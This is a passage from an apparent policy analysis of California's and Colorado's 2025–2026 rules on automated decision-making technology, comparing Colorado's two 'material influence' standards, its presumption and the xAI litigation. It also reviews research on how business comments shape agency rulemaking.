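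The Council's rules also drew less attention. *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) reports more than 40 public comment letters, whereas the privacy agency received hundreds in its second comment period alone. The rules covered only employment, so advertising companies had little reason to fight them. The Council also avoided some of the privacy agency's conflict with legislators over who should regulate AI, because it left developers' liability to the Legislature.

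Timing may have helped the Council's broad definition survive, because Governor Newsom sent his letter to the privacy agency a month after the Council had finished. It is unknown whether he would have objected to the definition, but the Council's rules were a less obvious target because he could describe them as enforcing an old ban on discrimination. Greater independence from the governor is unlikely to explain the outcome, since the Council is part of a state department within his administration.

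### What the definition gives applicants

The broad definition helps an applicant who already suspects discrimination, because the data the employer must keep may show how the software treated different groups. It does less for an applicant who doesn't know that software produced a score. The Council's rules create no general right to notice or to opt out. The proposal required disclosure only when an employer used software in withdrawing a conditional job offer because of a criminal record. The Council narrowed that provision from decisions that "involved" the software to decisions that relied on it at least in part.

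## Colorado's 2026 rules: a choice between two standards

In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law offered the public a choice of two definitions, while the agencies in California and New York City had put forward one at a time. In October it picked Standard 2, the narrower definition, which business groups preferred. But it kept a presumption that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to cut. Under that presumption, a score will usually count as an influence on a decision if the decision-maker saw it. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who heads the department, adopted rules on November 19.

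### From the 2024 act to the 2026 act

The legislature narrowed the law before the department wrote any rules. Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems. According to Proskauer, it would have required risk management programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures. Legislators delayed its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect.

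On March 17, 2026, a work group convened by Governor Jared Polis proposed replacing the existing law with a framework built on transparency and notice. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) calls the framework "far narrower" than that law. Legislators introduced a similar bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
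|---|---|---|
| Technology | High-risk AI systems | Any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person |
| Link to the decision | The output is a "substantial factor": it assists the decision and could alter the outcome | The output "materially influences" the decision: it is a non-de minimis factor and affects the outcome |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, risk programs, impact assessments, disclosures | Notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, correction of data, human review |

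Colorado's new law omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the impact assessments, which Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* counts among the most controversial parts of the old law. But the new law defines the technology more broadly. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the definition extends beyond AI to tools that employers used long before the recent boom. It could cover a points formula that a manager writes by hand, which New York City's rules probably exclude. The act does not cover decisions about independent contractors.

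In the 2024 act, "substantial factor" was an easier test to meet than its name suggests, because an output only had to assist a decision and be capable of changing it. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes "materially influence" as a higher bar. The main difference is that the 2026 act requires an actual effect on the decision, not just a possible one. Suppose a recruiter sees a low software score for a nurse but rejects her because she has no nursing license. The score could have altered the outcome, which might have been enough under the 2024 act.

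Comments to the department can't explain this change, because the new test was in the work group's framework before the department asked for comments. The lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought against the 2024 act can't explain it either, because xAI sued in April, after the work group wrote the framework. Federal pressure is harder to rule out. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department joined xAI's case under a presidential executive order from December 2025. The work group would have known about that order when it wrote its framework.

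### Human involvement in the 2023 privacy rules

The department also had its own earlier rules to draw on. Colorado's 2023 privacy regulations give people a right to opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions such as loans and jobs, and they sort profiling into three grades:

- In "solely automated" processing, no person reviews or oversees the result. The firm must honor an opt-out.
- In "human reviewed" processing, a person looks at the result but gives it no meaningful consideration. The firm must still honor an opt-out.
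- In "human involved" processing, a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change the outcome. The firm may refuse the opt-out, but it must explain why and give information about the profiling.

These grades depend on what the person did, while the 2026 act's standard depends on how much the software's output counted. A firm can reach different conclusions under the two for the same decision. For example, a loan officer may study a file carefully and still give the score great weight.

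### What commenters asked for before the proposal

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, the 2026 act required the department to write rules on explanations after adverse outcomes and on people's rights. The act made rules on "materially influence" optional. Colorado probably has one because early comments asked for clarity, whatever effect those comments had on its content.

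In June, the Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) invited comments on costs and effects on business operations, among other things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) replied in July that the act, as written, could cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity." It called its comments "intentionally directional" and saved its detailed requests for the formal proposal.

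CCIA asked the department to tighten the threshold, which it compared unfavorably with California's "replace or substantially replace" standard. It also wanted a presumption that the act doesn't cover general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output.

CCIA was right that Colorado's threshold is lower, but the legislature set that threshold, and an agency can't rewrite "guide or assist" as "replace." CCIA's proposed presumption would also have exempted some influential uses. Suppose a manager pastes two résumés into a chatbot, asks which candidate is stronger and hires the one it names. Under CCIA's approach, the tool would presumably be out of scope because the manager had full authority throughout, but the department adopted the opposite presumption.

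Consumer and children's groups took part at this stage too. EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay reminded the department that developers and users of this software remain subject to Colorado's other laws.

### Trifling or merely not substantial

The act does not cover software for a decision in which its output is only a "de minimis factor," so both standards define that term. Standard 1 limits it to factors whose effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental," while Standard 2 includes any factor that is "not a substantial factor."

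The Colorado Department of Law attached different questions to each standard. Standard 1's questions are mostly about the software's output: whether the decision-maker reviewed it before deciding, whether the decision matched it, and whether the decision-maker also saw the primary evidence and formed an independent judgment. Standard 2's questions are mostly about other factors: whether the decision-maker analyzed other information, whether that information supported the outcome, whether it played a significantly larger role than the output, and what expertise and authority the decision-maker had.

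The standards differ most for outputs with moderate influence on a decision. Suppose an employer gives a software score a quarter of the points in a hiring decision and splits the rest equally among three interviewers. A quarter of the points can easily decide between two close candidates, so the score is not trifling and Standard 1 covers it. The employer could argue that Standard 2 does not cover the score because the interviews together counted three times as much.

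That argument depends on adding up the other factors. Standard 2 refers to "other relevant factors" playing a significantly larger role, which could mean all of them together or each one separately. If they count together, a score could be the most important single factor and still be de minimis. In the earlier example, the score counts for 24% of a decision, more than any other criterion. New York's rules cover that score, but Colorado's Standard 2 might not.

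The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) concluded that companies could claim an exemption more easily under Standard 2, given how they now use these tools.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

An applicant can rarely find out how much a score counted. Both August standards dealt with this through the same presumption. The department would presume material influence if the software constrained the options, set a threshold or produced something like a score, ranking or recommendation, and if that output met three conditions:

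1. It was about the person affected.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or the firm used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
3. It was consistent with the outcome.

The firm would then have to produce evidence that the output did not matter enough for the rules to apply. Because the presumption was the same in both versions, Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) told employers to expect the rules to cover any tool that ranks or scores people, whichever standard the department chose. The standards differed in the evidence they listed for rebutting the presumption.

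| Evidence the firm could offer | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output | Listed | Not listed |
| The decision-maker never saw the output | Listed | Not listed |
| The decision went against the output | Listed | Not listed |
| A documented, consistently applied rule settled the matter, such as a minimum grade average | Listed | Not listed |
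| The decision-maker had the expertise and authority to decide, and independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome | Only if it shows judgment independent of the output | Listed |

In the earlier example, the bank's loan officer reads a score of 40 out of 100, then goes through the applicant's payslips, debts and repayment history, and refuses the loan. The presumption applies under both standards. Under Standard 1, the bank has a weak case, because she saw the score first and then agreed with it. Its case would be much stronger if she had written down her recommendation before opening the score. Under Standard 2, the bank can show that she knows lending, had authority to approve the loan and found good reasons in the file to refuse it, which will probably be enough.

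Yet none of that evidence shows how much the score influenced her decision. A low score may have led her to read the payslips more skeptically, which is how automation bias would affect a careful reviewer. Standard 2 bases the exemption on how much weight the output carried, but lets a firm support its claim with evidence about the quality of the review. In practice, this brings the Colorado test closer to the state's 2023 privacy rules and to California's rule, which excludes systems that have a qualified reviewer.

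Unlike California's test, Standard 2 requires expertise in the subject of the decision but not in the software's output, so an officer who understands loans but doesn't know what the score measures could still qualify.

### Does Standard 2 fit the statute?

Many factors are more than negligible but less than substantial, and Standard 2 treats them all as de minimis. The day after the attorney general adopted the rules, Zweifel-Keegan summarized the Colorado law in terms close to Standard 1, writing that "incidental, trivial or clerical uses do not count."

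The department's August draft also fits Standard 1 better. Its sample explanation for a rejected job applicant describes a software score that counts equally with the interviewers' scores (Colorado Department of Law). An employer owes that explanation only if the score materially influenced the decision. If two employees interviewed the applicant and each score had the same weight, the software accounted for a third of the result. Under Standard 2, the employer could then dispute whether it owed an explanation.

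One argument on the other side is that the statute's term is "materially influence," and lawyers usually take "material" to mean more than barely noticeable. Another is that the legislature wanted a higher bar than in 2024 and expressly allowed the department to clarify the term with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators." The department said it based both standards on the act's wording, Colorado case law on "de minimis," and the comments.

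The comparison with 2024 supports Standard 2 less than it seems to. The legislature had already made the test stricter by requiring that the output actually affect the outcome, so "non-de minimis" didn't need to make it stricter too. Reviving "substantial factor" is also awkward. In the 2024 act, the term described any output that assisted a decision and could have changed it, which is a broader test than Standard 1. Under that definition, Standard 2 would cover nearly everything. The department plainly meant something else, as the sentence about a "significantly larger role" shows, but it used a term that the legislature had defined differently two years earlier and then dropped.

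Standard 1 is the better reading of the statute. A court might still accept Standard 2, particularly since the department had express authority to clarify the term. But the question may never reach a court, because the firms that gain from the narrower reading have no reason to challenge it.

### The October draft

The department set a September 4 deadline for comments meant to influence a revised draft, which gave commenters 24 days. The Chamber backed Standard 2 in a comment filed on the deadline. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, also backed it. The interim draft came out on October 6 and adopted Standard 2.

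The draft also drew on Standard 1. According to Crenshaw, who wrote the Chamber's October comments, a firm could now rebut the presumption with consistently applied cut-offs and "other contemporaneous evidence," as well as with an independent review of substantial information. Fixed cut-offs had appeared only in Standard 1's list, so businesses got Standard 2's definition and at least one means of rebuttal from the standard they had opposed.

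They did not get rid of the presumption. The Chamber argued that it "conflates correlation with causation," because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software. The point is correct, though limited. If a careful loan officer would have agreed with the software in 90 of 100 cases without seeing a score, the presumption applies to all 90 once she does see it, and a more accurate tool will trigger it more often.

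But the presumption only settles who has to produce evidence, and the bank has the files. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what an officer was thinking when she refused a loan. The Chamber also asked the department to strike the condition that the software's output match the outcome. On its own, that edit would have broadened the presumption, since the condition protects firms whose employees overrule the software. But the Chamber wanted to replace the presumption's trigger altogether with a test based on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent analysis.

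In making this case, the Chamber accused the department of going beyond the statute's text. It did not make that complaint about Standard 2, which departed from the text in the Chamber's favor.

The Chamber's other main request on scope was to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" eligibility checks, on the grounds that they exercise no discretion. Granting it would have undone part of the legislature's decision to regulate more than AI. A fixed rule can also do a lot of damage if the cut-off or the data is wrong, although applicants may find the rule easier to understand than a statistical score.

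The remaining complaints concerned firms' duties. The interim draft required firms to identify by name the data brokers, courts, schools, employers and other sources behind an adverse decision, and the Chamber thought categories of source should be enough. It also objected to giving people their actual scores, warning that someone could use them to work out how a fraud or credit model operates. The threshold mattered because a firm that shows the output was de minimis avoids these duties for that decision.

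Other groups testified at the hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply. EPIC called the proposed ADMT rules a positive step, but its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of them would let deployers, the firms that use the software, "continue to avoid responsibility."

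The department made businesses only a small concession on timing. In a cover letter to the interim draft, it said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms came into compliance. The Chamber had wanted at least 12 months or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines, and it noted that a statement of policy is not binding. It also complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost. Opponents had no official figure to quote, as with California's civil rights rules. In Colorado, anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposal's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

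### How much the comments explain

There is fairly good evidence that comments influenced the choice of Standard 2. The department offered both standards, said it had no settled position, heard from business groups that wanted Standard 2, and adopted it within five weeks of the September deadline. Crenshaw described several of the October revisions as "responsive to the September 4 comment cycle." As a lobbyist, he had some reason to speak well of a draft that went his way, but he also knew in detail what his members had requested.

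Standard 2's wording is poor evidence of where the standard came from. Its references to a reviewer's authority and independent analysis resemble CCIA's July request about "full decision authority," but also the department's own 2023 privacy rules and California's three-part test. The department could therefore have written the same standard without reading any business comments.

The department also knew that xAI, backed by the federal government, would resume its lawsuit once the rules were finished. A narrower rule gives them less to challenge. Nothing in the department's notice suggests that it chose Standard 2 for this reason, but an agency would be unlikely to disclose such a motive.

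### What the attorney general adopted

The adopted rules keep the presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions (Staney, 2026). Most of the evidence an employer can use to rebut the presumption, including authority, expertise and an independent review of "substantial information," comes from Standard 2.

The list also requires the decision-maker to have had "the time reasonably necessary" for the review. Neither August standard mentioned time, and California's privacy agency had refused to add similar wording to its own test.

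The rules include an example from hiring. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. Because the manager saw the score, the department presumes that it influenced the decision, but the employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

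In Staney's account of that example, the presumption applies because the manager saw the score, whether or not the decision matched it. An employer can instead use the fact that a decision went against the software as evidence in its defense. The department may have dropped the matching condition from the trigger, as the Chamber had asked, but not replaced the trigger as the Chamber had intended. If so, the presumption now covers more decisions than it did in August. The practical burden on employers would be small, since a record of the score and the outcome is enough to show that they differed.

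For most employers, the bigger change will be having to keep records. A company may fail to rebut the presumption if its recruiters decide carefully but keep no notes, and may succeed with good paperwork even if they rely heavily on the score. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, writes that companies tracked how fast recruiters decided but "never tracked how" they decided.

An employer that can't rebut the presumption must send a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15. If the applicant asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it.

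As of December 3, the rules were adopted but not yet final.

### The lawsuit and enforcement

The attorney general can't enforce the act immediately when it takes effect on January 1. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that he, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked a federal court in April to suspend the case. The US District Court for the District of Colorado granted the request on April 27 in its *Minute Order* (2026). The order covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the 2026 legislative session, so it also applies to SB 26-189.

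Under the order, xAI has 28 days after "final adoption" of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block the law while the case continues. The deadline is December 17 if November 19 counts as final adoption, but later if the 28 days start only when the rules become final. xAI may also amend its complaint, and will need to do so to challenge the new act, because the original complaint was about a law that no longer exists.

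The attorney general may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs no later than 14 days after the court rules on that request. This protects firms more than an ordinary delay would. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant in January 2027 because of its software's output and never explains why. If the court denies the injunction on March 1, the attorney general can enforce the act against violations after March 15, but the order still bars him from pursuing the January one.

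The tenant can't sue under the act either, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Firms have 60 days to fix a violation once enforcement begins. Colorado's discrimination laws still apply in the meantime. The court order may give businesses some of the extra time the department refused them in October, but how much depends on when the judge rules.

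## What studies of rulemaking find about business influence

Businesses got many of the changes they wanted in California, New York City and Colorado, but a few cases can't show whether that is typical. Research on federal agencies, which covers many more rules, shows that businesses take part in rulemaking far more than anyone else. Several of the larger studies find that agencies tend to change rules in the direction businesses want, particularly when nobody else is lobbying. There is much less evidence that these changes harm the public, because few studies measure what a change does in practice.

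### Comments and final rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent about 57% of the comments, and public interest groups sent 6%. The study found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not, and that businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

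Studies of this kind usually record whether each commenter wanted stricter or looser regulation and then check whether the rule moved that way. This lets researchers compare many rules at once, but it can treat small and large changes alike. If a trade association asks an agency to abandon a rule and the agency only drops one reporting form, researchers may count that as a success for the association.

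Two studies that looked at the substance of changes found that rules changed less. Golden (1998) found notable substantive changes in only one of the rules she studied, and West (2004) found that most rules in his sample changed little between the proposal and the final text (both summarized in Walters 2019, *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*).

The most detailed count is in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), for which Wagner, Barnes and Peters followed 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limited toxic air pollution from one industry, such as boat manufacturing. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting bribes, job offers and cozy relationships. If its rules favored industry, the rulemaking process would be a more likely cause than corrupt staff.

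| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts with the EPA before the proposal, per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules they commented on | 100% | 48% |
| Rules they challenged after adoption, leaving out 7 joint challenges | 9 | 4 |

The EPA made about 13 significant changes to each rule in response to comments, and 83% of them weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

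These figures are less precise than they look. The EPA rarely named the commenters when it explained its changes, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule. They could not tell major changes from minor ones. The law students who classified the changes often disagreed, especially about changes that favored public interest groups.

The number of weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups. The likelier explanation is that big, contested rules attract more comments from everyone and go through more changes, not that these groups persuaded the EPA to weaken its rules. The same pattern may explain some of the link between industry comments and weaker rules.

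Wagner and colleagues found that the EPA was more inclined to weaken rules in response to industry comments under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush, so party politics doesn't explain industry's influence.

### Before the proposal and after the comments

The EPA took almost four years, on average, to draft each proposal, and industry was in regular contact with the agency during that time. It is hard to know what those contacts achieved, because there are no earlier public drafts to compare with the proposals.

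Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, partly got around this problem. Ex parte contact is communication between an agency and an interested party outside the public comment process. Yackee studied 19 rules from seven federal transportation agencies. Each began with an "advance notice", in which an agency describes what it might do and asks for views before drafting a proposal. She could therefore compare the agency's first ideas with its later proposal, and survey the people who had commented on those first ideas.

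In one study, 49 of the 126 people who answered a question about ex parte contact had spoken or written to officials off the record. They had an estimated 82% chance of seeing the rule move in the direction they wanted, compared with 58% for the others.

Businesses accounted for only 31% of the people with such contacts. Government bodies, mostly state transportation departments, accounted for 39% and rated their own influence highest, while businesses rated theirs lowest. Early access therefore doesn't always favor industry. It may favor industry at the EPA because state regulators and environmental groups were in touch with the agency much less often.

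The survey has limits too. Few federal rules start with an advance notice, and an agency that issues one may be unusually open to persuasion. People who expect to win may also be more likely to call the agency. But the survey showed that lobbyists sometimes want to stop a rule altogether, which comparisons of proposals with final rules miss. The agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules, and off-the-record contact seemed to help people who wanted that result, though seven rules are too few to be sure.

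Kimberly Krawiec's 2013 study examined the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, she read every comment in the rulemaking and every log of the agencies' meetings with interested parties. The review places her work among studies that find the comment process "systemically biased in favor of regulated firms". The Volcker Rule was unusually important and contentious, so it may not be representative, but reading the meeting logs allowed her to examine private lobbying that a count of comments would miss.

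Most federal agencies must also send their most significant rules to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Outside groups can lobby OMB after the comment period closes. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. They used software to compare the text each agency sent to OMB with the text it published, ignoring punctuation and formatting.

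Rules changed more when groups lobbied OMB. Lobbying by businesses alone made change more likely, while lobbying by public interest groups alone did not. Walters reports that each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change in the text.

Haeder and Yackee expected groups to succeed more when they agree, because officials can satisfy every group that visits OMB with one edit if they all have the same complaint, while any edit will anger someone if they disagree. This would explain why business does best when it is unopposed, but not why public interest groups gained nothing when they were unopposed too.

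In *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, the Center for Progressive Reform took the results as further evidence that White House review of rules, which OIRA conducts within OMB, is fundamentally deregulatory. The advocacy group may be right, since businesses usually lobby for weaker rules. But the software measured how much of the text changed, not how much protection the public lost.

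Lobbying can continue after a rule is final. The EPA revised 70% of the air-pollution rules at least once, mostly without taking comments. Some of these revisions corrected technical details, and Wagner and colleagues couldn't tell how many resulted from pressure.

### Why business comments succeed

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can operate together.

Submitting more comments gives business an advantage even if the agency treats every letter fairly. Agencies don't count comments as votes, but each well-supported comment can raise a new problem that the agency has to answer, and thirty-five detailed letters will usually identify more problems than two. A thousand copies of one letter may therefore have less effect than ten letters about different clauses.

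Companies have better technical information about how their equipment works, what it costs and which requirements would be impossible to meet. Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an EPA official said the agency consulted industry because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". In another case, a company spent about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation and gave it to the EPA before the agency had started its own work.

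Similarly, in the survey of transportation rules, people with off-the-record contacts were 52% more likely than other participants to give officials data or studies, and 62% more likely to suggest wording for the rule.

"Information capture", a term Wagner uses in the title of a 2010 article, is the idea that the volume and complexity of the material can give industry an advantage, even if every document is accurate. An agency that may have to defend its rule in court can't safely ignore a technical submission, and there are few limits on how much a company can send. If a trade association files 3,000 pages of test results, the agency may be able to hire contractors to read them, but a consumer group with two lawyers probably can't. The group may then give up on that rule, leaving industry as the only informed participant.

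The EPA figures fit this account, since public interest groups stayed out of more than half the rules. But these groups might have stayed out of short, simple rules too, for lack of money or interest. A better test is whether participation falls as rules become more complex. According to Yackee's 2019 review, Pagliari and Young (2016) found this pattern in financial regulation, where more technically complex rules drew fewer kinds of groups.

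In federal rulemaking, a group that didn't comment on a rule usually can't challenge it in court later. A detailed comment therefore shows the agency what arguments it might face in a lawsuit. A lawsuit can delay a rule for years, and companies may avoid the cost of complying in the meantime, so suing can save them money even if they eventually lose. In a case study of the federal workplace safety agency, Schmidt found that formal comments were the most influential kind of input because they carried an immediate risk of litigation.

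The law also makes it safer for an agency to delete a proposed requirement than to add a new one. Courts can strike down a final rule that goes too far beyond the proposal, since the public had no chance to comment on the new material. An agency that wants to add a major duty may therefore have to hold another comment period. Deleting a duty is less risky because the public could have defended it during the original comment period. This favors anyone who wants less regulation, whether or not their arguments are better, and may be one reason the EPA rejected so many requests to strengthen its rules.

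Because late changes are risky, agencies try to settle the main questions before they publish a proposal. Groups that take part early can help decide which options the agency considers, while those that arrive during the comment period often have to argue about details. Industry may also learn about a rule sooner than environmental groups do, because the agency asks companies, but not those groups, for data while it is drafting.

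Officials who spend years talking mainly to one industry may come to see problems the way people in that industry do, even if no one threatens or bribes them. Richard Olney, who became US attorney general in 1893, predicted that the commission regulating railroads would grow more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things".

Shared outlook is the hardest of these explanations to test, because it requires evidence of what officials believe. Researchers have instead looked at people who move between government and industry. Yackee cites a study by Young and colleagues (2017), which found that organizations with closer employment ties to the US Securities and Exchange Commission were more likely to comment on its rules. That suggests insiders know when and how to take part, but it doesn't show that the commission favored their comments.

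### Coalitions, legislators and mass campaigns

Groups can also gain influence by working together. Maraam Dwidar, whose research the Niskanen Center discusses in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of different kinds of organizations. This may be because an agency learns more when a hospital, a union and a software company agree than when three software companies do, or because a broad coalition is politically harder to refuse.

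Advocacy groups often try to show broad support by asking the public to send comments. Judge-Lord finds in *Public Pressure* that these campaigns concentrate on a small share of rules. Most commenters supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which reflected the politics of the groups that organized the campaigns. A tally of such comments is therefore better evidence of who mobilized than of what the public as a whole wants.

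The campaigns' effect is hard to measure. In a companion chapter, *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord suggests that groups may decide whether to run a campaign partly based on their chances of winning. Campaigns will look less effective than they are if groups save them for fights they expect to lose, and more effective if groups run them to claim credit for likely victories.

Support from legislators seems to help more clearly. Coalitions did better when they persuaded more members of Congress to back them, but members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions and less with the public interest coalitions that run most mass campaigns. Some of the apparent effect of business comments may therefore come from legislators who want the same thing. In California, for example, 18 legislators signed a letter that CalChamber wrote.

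In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress paid attention to a rule. Attention from the president made no such difference. Agencies also responded less to interest groups when Congress had clearly authorized the rule, since an agency with firm instructions has less room to give commenters what they want.

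### Do businesses win because they are right?

Business comments may succeed because they are more specific and point out real mistakes. If so, an agency that accepts them is using the comment process as intended.

*When Will They Listen*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. Many successful comments may therefore have made rules clearer without making them much weaker. The pattern could also mean that agencies grant small requests because they take little effort.

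Walters points out that the questions left open late in a rulemaking are mostly technical, so the people with the most technical knowledge unsurprisingly prevail on them. A business can also win a change to a rule that still greatly benefits the public. If the EPA slightly raised the permitted level of an air pollutant after power companies objected, a study would record business influence even if the rule still prevented thousands of deaths.

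Agencies may also propose stricter rules than they want, expecting industry to push back. In that case, most changes would weaken the proposal, but the agency would end up with roughly the rule it had intended. Wagner and colleagues doubt that this works well in practice, because a court judges each objection separately and gives the agency no credit for having met industry halfway. They did not have the agency's earliest internal drafts, which they would have needed to test the idea.

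#### Evidence from petitions

Walters looked for agency capture in rulemaking petitions, where it would be easy to find. Anyone can petition a federal agency to create, change or repeal a rule, and the agency has wide discretion to refuse, so a captured agency could use petitions to give businesses what they want. He collected all 290 petitions that three agencies received between 2000 and 2016. The agencies regulate consumer products, meat and poultry, and vehicle safety.

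Businesses filed 59% of the petitions. When an agency answered, it granted about 41% of business petitions and 28% of the others. Successful petitions were often narrow. Car manufacturers, for example, complained that they couldn't buy some of the child seats they needed for airbag tests because the government's list included models no longer on sale. Walters concluded that businesses have an advantage but that there is "little evidence of full-on regulatory capture".

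His results are good evidence that businesses don't control these agencies, which granted fewer than half of the business petitions. They are weaker evidence that the agencies treated everyone equally. Public interest groups had less than a 50% chance of getting an answer and about a 34% chance of success if they got one, which gives them at most about a one-in-six chance of winning. But their petitions were also more ambitious, since nearly all of them sought substantive new regulation, which agencies are slow to adopt for anyone.

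The petitions also show that businesses sometimes want more regulation. Large companies asked for stricter rules in 13 of their 25 petitions, and smaller companies did so in 29 of 72. General Motors, for instance, wanted the government to require daytime running lamps on all new cars and light trucks. Such a rule may improve safety, but it can also burden competitors that don't yet have the technology.

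Researchers distinguish between two kinds of regulatory capture. In "corrosive" capture, companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. In "anti-competitive" capture, they support regulation that keeps rivals out. A study that counts only changes that weaken rules will miss the second kind.

#### What would settle the question

The share of changes that favor business can't show whether agencies are learning from comments or giving in to pressure. Companies have good reason to report mistakes that make a rule too strict and little reason to report those that make it too lenient. If only businesses had the resources to look for mistakes, an agency that accepted only accurate comments would still weaken its rule more often than strengthen it.

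Researchers could learn more by comparing equally specific and well-supported requests from different groups. Equal acceptance rates would make information the better explanation for business influence, while a higher rate for businesses would mean something else was helping them. An experiment could go further by showing officials the same comment under different letterheads.

Checking whether companies' predictions came true would also help. If an industry said a requirement would be unaffordable, researchers could look at what happened in places that adopted it anyway. An agency that repeatedly accepts inflated cost estimates is doing more than learning from experts. Researchers could check the agency's files to see whether it tested a company's claims or copied them.

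Timing also helps distinguish the influence of information from that of pressure. A change of mind after an agency receives new data favors the information explanation, while pressure is more likely if the agency already had the data and moved only after a threat to sue or a call from a politician.

Yackee acknowledges in her review that most existing studies can't make these distinctions because they use observational data. Her study of 36 transportation rules found that businesses took part often and influenced some rules but did not dominate. She suggests that state and local officials may have helped prevent capture by giving the agencies another source of information. If so, an agency can reduce its dependence on industry without excluding it.

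### Early evidence on AI policy

Research on AI policy is at a much earlier stage. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers think about. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. These answers resemble the findings on federal rulemaking, where early access and technical knowledge also matter. But the study recorded what experts believed companies were doing and didn't trace a company's request into a law or rule, so it can't show how often these methods succeed.

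Groves and colleagues' analysis of comments on New York City's hiring rules is closer to the federal studies because it deals with an actual regulation, but it covers only one rulemaking.

### What carries over to states and cities

Technical arguments probably have an advantage in state rulemaking too, since researchers have seen it in one case. Yackee describes work by Jewell and Bero (2007) on California's ergonomics rules, which aim to prevent workplace injuries from repeated movements. Their work suggests that officials paid more attention to the abstract and technical arguments that large businesses often make than to the moral and personal arguments common in citizens' comments.

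Early access also matters in states. Yackee's study of rulemaking in one state found that the most successful groups had the resources to lobby in several ways, such as filing comments and talking privately with officials. A state agency with few technical staff might depend on such groups even more than a federal agency does, though the study doesn't establish this.

The effect of lawsuits depends on each state's law. Adding a duty may be easier at a California agency than at a federal one, because California agencies need only a short extra comment period for related changes.

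The findings on White House review don't apply directly to the states, because OMB's system of reviewing drafts and logging meetings with lobbyists is federal. Governors can put pressure on agencies too, but the estimate of 2.3 percentage points per meeting doesn't measure how a governor's office would respond to the same lobbying.

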